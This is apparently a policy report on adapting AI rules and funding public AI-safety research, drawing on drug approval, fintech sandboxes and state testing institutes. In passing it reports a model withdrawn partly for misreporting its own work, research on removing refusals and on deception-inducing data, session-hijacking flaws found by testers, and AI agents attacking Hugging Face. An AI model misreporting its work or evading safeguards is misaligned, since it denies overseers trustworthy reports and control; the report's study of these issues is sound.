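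### Did evidence or pressure drive the change?

The EU has already made one large revision to the AI Act. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026, with a further year for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed starting the duties automatically once the technical standards were ready, with a latest date in case they never were. The final law dropped this trigger and set later fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

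The standards were late, and without them companies could not be sure how to comply. This was evidence that the rules were not ready, but it gave no reason to think the systems were less harmful than legislators had believed in 2024. Large companies had also campaigned for a delay. The late standards could justify postponing the duties that depended on them, but they are a weaker reason to postpone simpler duties such as keeping records.

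Pressure and evidence usually arrive together, as the next table shows.

| Change | New evidence | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| US particle limits moved to smaller particles | Studies linked these most strongly to illness | Lawsuits forced some late reviews of air standards |
| US accident investigators became independent, 1975 | Cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft had failed in flight | A public dispute over who had resisted repairs |
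| EU postponed its high-risk duties, 2026 | Technical standards were late | Companies campaigned for more time |
| California's governor sought a wider definition of incidents, 2026 | The Hugging Face attack fell outside the clear terms of SB 53 | Public alarm at the attack |

Lobbying is therefore a poor guide to whether a change was justified. Two better tests are whether the new evidence concerns the harm the rule is meant to prevent and whether it supports the full extent of the change. The particle limits do well on both tests, while the EU's postponement does badly on the first and only partly well on the second.

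### Cancer drugs approved on provisional evidence

Medicine has the longest record of provisional approval. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit.

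In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed the cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. They counted each use of a drug separately, which gave 46 approvals with more than five years of follow-up.

| What the confirmatory trials showed | Approvals | What happened to the approval | Approvals |
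|---|---|---|---|
| Longer survival or better quality of life | 20 (43%) | Became regular | 29 (63%) |
| Neither | 19 (41%) | Ended in withdrawal | 10 (22%) |
| No result yet | 7 (15%) | Still provisional, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 (15%) |

The FDA must have given regular approval to at least nine uses for which no trial had shown longer survival or better quality of life. Many conversions to regular approval relied on another surrogate, the time before the cancer grew again. Patients may value that time, and a drug without proven benefit may still help them. But in one of the 48 conversions in the wider sample, the FDA granted regular approval despite a negative confirmatory trial. In AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), Cliff warns that the agency gives up much of its leverage when it grants regular approval, because it becomes harder to get further trials finished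 or to withdraw the drug.

Withdrawals seemed to get faster, taking 9.9 years for the earliest approvals in the period and 3.6 years for the latest. Part of this is an artefact, since a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to be withdrawn by the time of the study.

Starting the confirmatory trial early appears to shorten the time to regular approval. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 102 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs granted since 1992 that were converted to regular approval, after a median of 3.1 years. The median was 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already under way at the first approval and 5.6 years when it was not. Companies with promising drugs may also start trials sooner, so the early start probably does not explain the whole difference. In December 2022, Congress let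 the FDA require that confirmatory trials be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance scheme for older people, received cancer drugs under accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020. About 17% of them took a drug for a use that later lost its approval. Early access added about 76,000 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of those years. An agency that refused all such provisional approvals would have avoided many useless treatments, but it would also have lost the three that added most of the benefit.

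Companies and officials may also avoid a provisional route if it is strict. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that the FDA gives some cancer drugs regular approval from the start based on surrogate measures, which removes the requirement for a confirmatory trial.

### Provisional approval for AI models

A benchmark score, like tumour shrinkage in a cancer drug trial, is quick to measure but may or may not predict what happens in use, as the biology trial with novices showed. A regulator could therefore allow a hosted model on the strength of its test results for, say, a year, provided that a study of its real effects had already enrolled its first participants. The permission would lapse by default if the developer did not deliver the study. Seven provisional approvals for cancer drugs were still open after more than six years,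 which suggests that this default matters.

Half of the patients in a drug trial can get the older treatment, but once everyone can use an AI model, no unexposed group is left for comparison. A lottery for early access provides a comparison group for a few weeks, which is long enough to count serious mistakes but not to measure effects on jobs or schools.

A bigger difficulty is that an AI model may be replaced before a study of it ends, whereas a drug remains the same molecule throughout its confirmatory trial. If a developer replaces its main model every six months, a model studied for 3.1 years will be six generations old when the study ends. Regulators would do better to require studies of things that outlast a single model, such as a type of filter or a way of giving agents access to email. Those results can carry over to the next model, though somebody has to check that they still hold.

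Provisional approval makes sense only for hosted models, because pharmacies can stop selling a withdrawn drug but nobody can recall published weights. There is also reason to demand more evidence before provisionally releasing a model with dangerous abilities than the FDA demands for a cancer drug, because a cancer patient accepts an uncertain drug in the hope of living longer, whereas the victim of a cyberattack gets nothing from the model that helped the attacker.

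### The British financial sandbox

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial technology in 2016. Firms apply with a new product, and those accepted test it on a limited number of customers for six months. They must report regularly and have safeguards and a way to compensate customers. Each firm gets a case officer who explains the regulations. More than 50 countries have since set up sandboxes, and the EU AI Act provides for national ones for AI.

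*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied how entering the sandbox affected firms' funding. The authority had admitted 118 firms in five groups by April 2019, so the study could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. It also compared participants with similar firms that never entered. In both comparisons, entry raised the capital a firm obtained by about 15%, or roughly $700,000. A later version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), finds that participants were also more likely to survive and took out more patents.

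The 15% figure measures funding, not whether the sandbox prevented harm. Funding could have risen just as much if the sandbox had admitted reckless products and the regulator had learned nothing. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too soon to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability. To find out whether a sandbox makes people safer, a researcher would have to compare customers' losses and complaints at firms that had been through it with those at similar firms that had not, and check how often a test led the regulator to change a rule.

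Most of the extra money came within two quarters of entry, which Cornelli and colleagues take as a sign that investors treated admission as a certificate of quality. Customers of an AI sandbox might similarly treat admission as a certificate of safety before the test had produced any results. Even a test that found no harm would prove little about rare harms, because a sandbox admits too few customers to reveal them.

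### Approving changes in advance

Medical software offers a more precise way to handle updates. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device has to apply to the FDA again, which suits a hip implant better than software that improves with new data. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer of an AI device can get approval for future changes along with the device itself. The plan has to contain three things:

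1. **The changes.** The manufacturer describes what it intends to modify, such as retraining the software on scans from additional hospitals.
2. **The method.** It sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results that an update must achieve.
3. **The impact.** It assesses what the changes could do to the device's benefits and risks.

The manufacturer can then make any change that stays within the plan without a new application. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one such update, to software called Fibresolve that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting ill patients and clearing healthy ones. The developers also had to show that it did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients, and test it on people whose data they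 had not used in training.

The fixed targets guard against the gradual decline that can occur when a regulator compares each update only with the last one. The plans are still uncommon. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. That figure does not show whether devices with a plan are safer.

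The method fits narrow changes to a frontier model better than it fits whole new models, because a frontier model has no single task, like a diagnosis, to get right, and a new generation is too different from the last to count as an update. A regulator could let a developer revise its filter for dangerous questions without a fresh review as long as the new version still blocked at least 98% of a fixed set of questions. This permission would not cover other changes, such as giving the model control of a user's computer. The regulator would have to keep the questions secret and replace them from time to time.

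### Investment, lobbying and the direction of change

Companies can plan more easily for a review on a known date, with a notice period before any change takes effect, than for the unscheduled reviews they would still face without one. Anthropic, for example, lost its two newest models three days after launch under export controls not written for chatbots. Companies still often object that they cannot invest under rules that keep changing. McCray and colleagues suspect that many firms would prefer a poor rule to an unstable one, and the sandbox study gives the objection some support. Firms raised more money when the regulator reduced their uncertainty, and those whose chief executive already had a background in financial law gained less. However, rule changes put data centres at less risk than it might seem, since a company can use the same chips for whichever models the rules allow.

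Each review gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule. McCray and colleagues suggest this may be why public-interest groups have never campaigned for planned adaptation, since a small charity that has won a rule once may not be able to afford to win it again every few years. All five American programmes limit the problem by separating the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. Lobbyists can still try to influence the decision-makers, but officials who ignore a published scientific assessment have to explain why. A fund for smaller groups to take part in reviews would also help. Avoiding reviews would do little to prevent lobbying, because companies that want a rule changed will lobby for it anyway, as they did in Brussels.

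The most serious objection is that changeable rules loosen more easily than they tighten. A company knows exactly what a rule costs it, while the people the rule protects usually do not know that it protects them. Two examples fit this pattern: regular drug approvals outnumbered demonstrated benefits by 29 to 20, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. But the EPA has moved its limits in both directions, and the EU law that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI-generated intimate imagery. The law required the air quality reviews, outside scientists took part, and opponents could sue. An AI rule without any of these safeguards is more likely to loosen over time.

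A regulator can also set different standards of evidence for loosening and tightening a rule. It should require much stronger evidence to loosen a limit on open weights than to tighten it, because it could not recall weights that developers released while the limit was looser.

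## What does long-term public investment in research buy?

A regulator who demands strong evidence before loosening a rule needs tests that can provide it. The earlier hypothetical example of an irreversible release gives a rough idea of what a better test is worth.

### The worth of a better test

In that example, the model was dangerous with probability 0.1 and would then do 600 units of harm, so the expected harm without a test was 60 units. A test that catches 30% of dangerous models prevents 18 of those units, and one that catches 70% prevents 42. The better test is worth 24 units more per release decision if it stops no more safe models than the old one. If it wrongly stopped about 40% of safe models instead of 10%, the lost benefits would cancel the gain.

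Suppose the better test costs 100 units to develop. A developer that uses it for two releases gains 48, even counting all the harm avoided to other people, so developing the test alone isn't worthwhile. If six developers use it for two releases each, the total gain is 288, but each would prefer that another paid. This is the usual economic argument for funding such work with taxes.

Tests also become less useful over time, because developers tune their models to them and the best models eventually get nearly everything right. If each release reduced the gain by a fifth, the test would be worth 24 units the first time, 19.2 the second, and about 120 in total. That is only slightly more than its cost of 100, so a testing programme needs money to keep replacing its tasks. A study of a single model can be worth even less, because it won't help with release decisions if it ends after the developer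 has replaced the model and its results don't apply to the successor.

The gain also depends on the release being hard to undo. When the developer could withdraw the model after a tenth of the harm, releasing at once was worth 84, while waiting for the better test would be worth only about 71. Public money for tests before release therefore does the most good for open-weight models and for dangers where the first incident could be catastrophic.

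### Computing power for outside researchers

Researchers outside AI companies need computers to run and alter models. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), gives them access to computing, data and models from federal agencies and more than 25 private partners. NSF reports that the pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. The award pays for running and coordinating the programme, not for research or new hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

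California's SB 53 provides for a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but only if the legislature funds it. Britain's AI Research Resource already includes supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge.

With this kind of access, a university group could download an open-weight model, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and measure how little training that takes. It could also train several small models on different data to see which data produce deceptive behaviour, but it could not train a frontier model. Ellen Zegura of NSF says in FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* that the agency "will be priced out of" the most powerful computing. She wants researchers to stay close enough to the frontier that a company could scale up an idea they had tested.

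Most of this work is not about safety. Bruch lists NAIRR's goals as speeding up discovery, training a workforce, widening the use of computing resources, and advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust". Only the last bears directly on release decisions.

Computing power doesn't give outsiders access to closed models or to records of how people use them. To find out whether a companion app makes people lonelier, a researcher would want to link users' hours on the app to their survey answers, but only the company has the hours. A public body could link the two with the users' consent and publish only the totals. In 2024, the NTIA recommended that the government help independent researchers get access to some closed models, partly to study how the models affect people's behaviour. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who test a public model, but it would not give them the company's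 usage records.

### State institutes and their budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American CAISI test models with the developers' cooperation, often before release. The US government recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports a smaller gap, with AISI receiving almost six times CAISI's funding and employing more than three times as many people. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million.

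The table compares these budgets and some related programmes with one developer's spending on computing.

| Recipient | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Testing and research |
| CAISI | $10 million a year | Testing and standards |
| NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI | At least $55 million in fiscal 2026 | AI research and measurement science |
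| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million over five years | Coordinating public access to computing |
| Britain's AI Economics Institute | £23 million more over three years | Studies of jobs, productivity and living standards |
| Anthropic | An estimated $5.93 billion or more in the first half of 2026 | Computing for training, research and internal use |

The figure for Anthropic, from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), is about $33 million a day. At that rate, CAISI's annual budget would cover about seven hours, and AISI's, using the Associated Press's ratio, about two and a half days.

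Testing a model costs far less than training one, so these institutes don't need to match a developer's spending, but they do need to pay people whom the developers also want to hire. If an expert costs $400,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 25 people and leaves nothing for computing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that this competition makes recruitment especially hard, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants experts to serve "tours of duty" in government. That would bring in people who know the latest methods, but CAISI also needs staff who stay long enough to recognise when a new model behaves differently from its predecessors.

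CAISI's budget has been the same for three fiscal years. A House bill would double it to $20 million, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year.

### Measurement science

Measurement science is the study of whether a test measures what it should and how large its error can be. A company that sets a warning line below a capability threshold has to guess how much its test understates a model's ability. A public laboratory could run 20 models through ten harnesses and publish how much the scores varied. Every developer could then base its safety margin on the same data, and a regulator could question a company that chose a much narrower margin.

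Nuclear power shows how useful publicly funded research can become. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a disaster in a complex system. An event tree starts with a fault and follows what happens next. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment then fails one time in ten, radiation escapes about once in a million years. The aerospace and chemical industries refined these methods, and regulators built them into their rules.

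Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose AI model that people use for almost anything. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what it is. They want lasting institutions to maintain and update risk models, which soon go out of date as attackers and defences change.

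In the United States, this work is funded mostly through NIST. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes Congress's instruction to spend at least $55 million on the work. NIST also runs a consortium that grew to about 280 members and now has six task groups, including one on the science of evaluation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so it is hard to tell whether the consortium has improved any test.

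### Studies that outlast a model

A study of social effects can stay useful through several generations of models if it follows people instead of a particular model. Researchers could, for example, test how well 12-year-olds write without help, repeat the same test every year as the models change, and record how much AI each child uses.

Such a study has to begin before nearly everyone has changed their habits, because nobody can later reconstruct how well the children wrote at the start. It also has to recruit more people than it needs at the end. The earlier comparison of companion-app users with non-users needed almost 15,000 people in each group. If a tenth of the participants drop out each year, the researchers must recruit about 25,000 for each group to have enough left after five years. If the funding stops after the second year, they will have paid for most of the recruitment and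 learned nothing about the long term.

Britain has started to fund research of this kind. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the AI Economics Institute as the world's first government-backed body dedicated to AI's economic effects. The institute's new funding covers three years, which is long enough to see whether firms hire fewer trainees but too short to follow the trainees' careers.

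By contrast, the American president's budget request for 2027 proposed cutting NSF by nearly 55% and closing its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). COSSA, which lobbies for social science, adds that the House bill would cut NSF by 20% and doesn't mention the directorate. Closing the directorate would weaken research on jobs, schools and loneliness, which no test before release can replace.

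### Bodies that summarise the evidence

Few governments can employ people to read everything published about AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report* does some of that work for all of them. Bengio and colleagues produced the 2026 edition with contributions from over 100 experts. The UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 countries each nominated an adviser, but the experts had the final say over the text. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which makes it harder for them to dismiss the summaries later but takes longer and lets them soften the wording.

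The UN also has a newer scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members are to publish an annual summary of the evidence without recommending particular policies.

Annual summaries are too infrequent to guide decisions about individual models. The 2026 safety report, for example, appeared in February, four months before Anthropic launched Fable 5. Annual summaries are more useful for laws and research budgets, which governments revise about once a year at most. They can also show where evidence is missing, but somebody else then has to pay for the research to fill those gaps.

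### When public research changed a decision

Publicly funded testers have found flaws that developers missed. CAISI's staff showed how to take control of a user's session in ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one working day. Transformer reports that the documentation for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that AISI's larger staff and budget help, though the two institutes may have had different amounts of time and access. The documentation doesn't show that either company would have delayed its release if the flaws had not been fixed.

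AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into step by step. Testers can reuse a range to see whether each new model gets further than the last one. They learn less from it about attacks on real companies, whose staff may notice the intruder and respond.

Long-term public research has had a larger effect on rules in other fields than in AI. A ten-year research programme on airborne particles helped the EPA shift its limits to smaller particles. That evidence, unlike a test of one AI model, stayed useful for decades because human lungs did not change.

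But good evidence does not always reach the people who decide. CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before the government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners in June, and CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. According to Transformer, the tests had little influence on the order, which resulted from a struggle between the president's advisers and business leaders.

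In the invented example, a developer that waits for a test but releases the model regardless of the result ends up with 21 units, nine fewer than if it had released the model immediately. A better test adds 24 units if the developer always acts on the results, 12 if it does so half the time, and nothing if it never does. Requiring officials to respond in writing to a test's findings could therefore raise the test's value as much as improving the test would.

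### Can research keep up with new models?

The most common objection is that companies replace their models faster than researchers can finish their studies. The biology trial with novices was published six months after its last session, and newer models were available by then.

Governments can keep a trained team ready. If it takes a year to recruit specialists, get them security clearances and build a laboratory, a government that starts only when a danger appears won't be ready before open-weight models catch up with closed ones, which takes roughly four months. A standing team can move to a new problem within days, although it has to drop its current work. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that Britain's October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go out of control. If the unit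 is ready in time, it could help the next organization attacked by AI agents, as Hugging Face was, find out whose agents they are.

AI systems can also speed up some of the research. For *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) used Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and then checked all the output himself. This works well for an economic model, because a person can check each step. It would have helped less with the biology trial. If AI had cut the analysis and writing from six months to one, the results would have come out in September 2025 instead of February 2026, but the novices would still have needed a whole summer in the laboratory.

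Checking is an even bigger problem when AI does safety research on other AI. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misreported its own work, and a model with that fault could also misreport safety test results. People would have to repeat at least a sample of its experiments, so the number of people competent to do this would limit how much of the research anyone could trust.

Gan's paper gives another reason to begin research early. In an invented example, the risk of a catastrophe grows by 2 percentage points a month over 18 months, and safety research halves that monthly increase once it is finished. Finishing the research after three months prevents 15 percentage points of risk, compared with only six if it takes 12 months.

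Gan applies the same reasoning to a developer's computing power. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, moving some computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers lose the equivalent of 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the period. These numbers are not forecasts, but the argument for starting early holds for any research whose results stay useful.

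### Do outsiders have the models they need?

University researchers usually get access to a closed model when the public does, and AI companies may still be keeping their most capable systems in-house. This makes it much harder for researchers to find out what the latest model can do. It matters less for measurement science, because researchers can develop a method on an older model and people with better access can apply it to a newer one.

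State institutes have earlier access, but they depend on the developers' goodwill. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models. The credits will let its scientists do far more than they could otherwise afford. But if the lab relies on them for its daily work, it might hesitate to publish something that embarrasses either company. The government could reduce that risk by getting the companies to commit the credits for several years and give up any right to withdraw them over a published result.

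### Funding after the next election

Long-term research depends on governments continuing to pay for it after the people who started it have left office. CAISI's first three years show how hard that is. It opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice under President Trump. In April 2026, the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned within months. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

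Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could suppress or soften findings the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, but as long as CAISI publishes no findings, outsiders cannot judge whether they have changed.

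Obernolte wants to put CAISI into law. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes him calling it "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency. NAIRR also lacks permanent status, although senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

A law makes an agency harder to close, but it doesn't guarantee a budget. The agency would be better protected if it also had a duty to publish results by a fixed date, a director whom the president could remove only for misconduct, and funding for several years at a time.

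An enthusiastic government may still fund research that doesn't help with release decisions. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the US government pledged the money in July for the use of AI in science, while Kratsios told Congress that federal research funding as a whole would fall in 2027. Using AI to find new materials may be an excellent investment, but it doesn't show whether the next model is safe to release.

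### Research instead of action

Politicians can also fund a study to avoid making a decision. When the Associated Press asked about CAISI, the White House replied that Trump had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers. The White House has not said how it will check whether companies keep the promises they made in September's voluntary accord, although officials could start checking without the council's report.

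When a government funds a study, it can make this kind of delay harder by stating which decision the study is for and what will happen if the results are late. For a study of filters on hosted models, it could announce that the current requirement will stay in force until the results arrive. People who want the requirement changed would then have a reason to help finish the study.

Refusing to fund research would not force anyone to act. A government with no testers still has to decide about the next model, and must rely on what its developer says. But extra money for testers is a poor substitute for a law if nobody has to follow their advice. Transformer points out that neither federal agencies nor AI companies are legally obliged to follow CAISI's.

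### Research that also makes models more capable

A cyber range that measures how well a model attacks a network can also be used to train the model to attack. Similarly, research on following instructions can make a model both safer and more capable. In Gan's simulations, deciding in advance what share of computing goes to safety has little downside, unless the safety work also makes models more capable.

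The risk that research will help developers build stronger models differs between projects. A survey of schoolchildren gives them almost nothing to use, but a large collection of realistic hacking tasks could be valuable training material. An institute can keep such tasks secret, publish models' scores on them, and let a few outside experts check their quality. It could release old tasks once most models can solve them.

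Public computing is too small to advance frontier AI by itself, since the NAIRR operations centre's annual budget equals about five hours of Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use. A good idea from a public project could still spread to companies with far more computing power, which Zegura counts as a benefit. For a programme meant to make releases safer, that possibility is a reason to spend first on tests, social studies and defences, which do less to help developers build more capable models.
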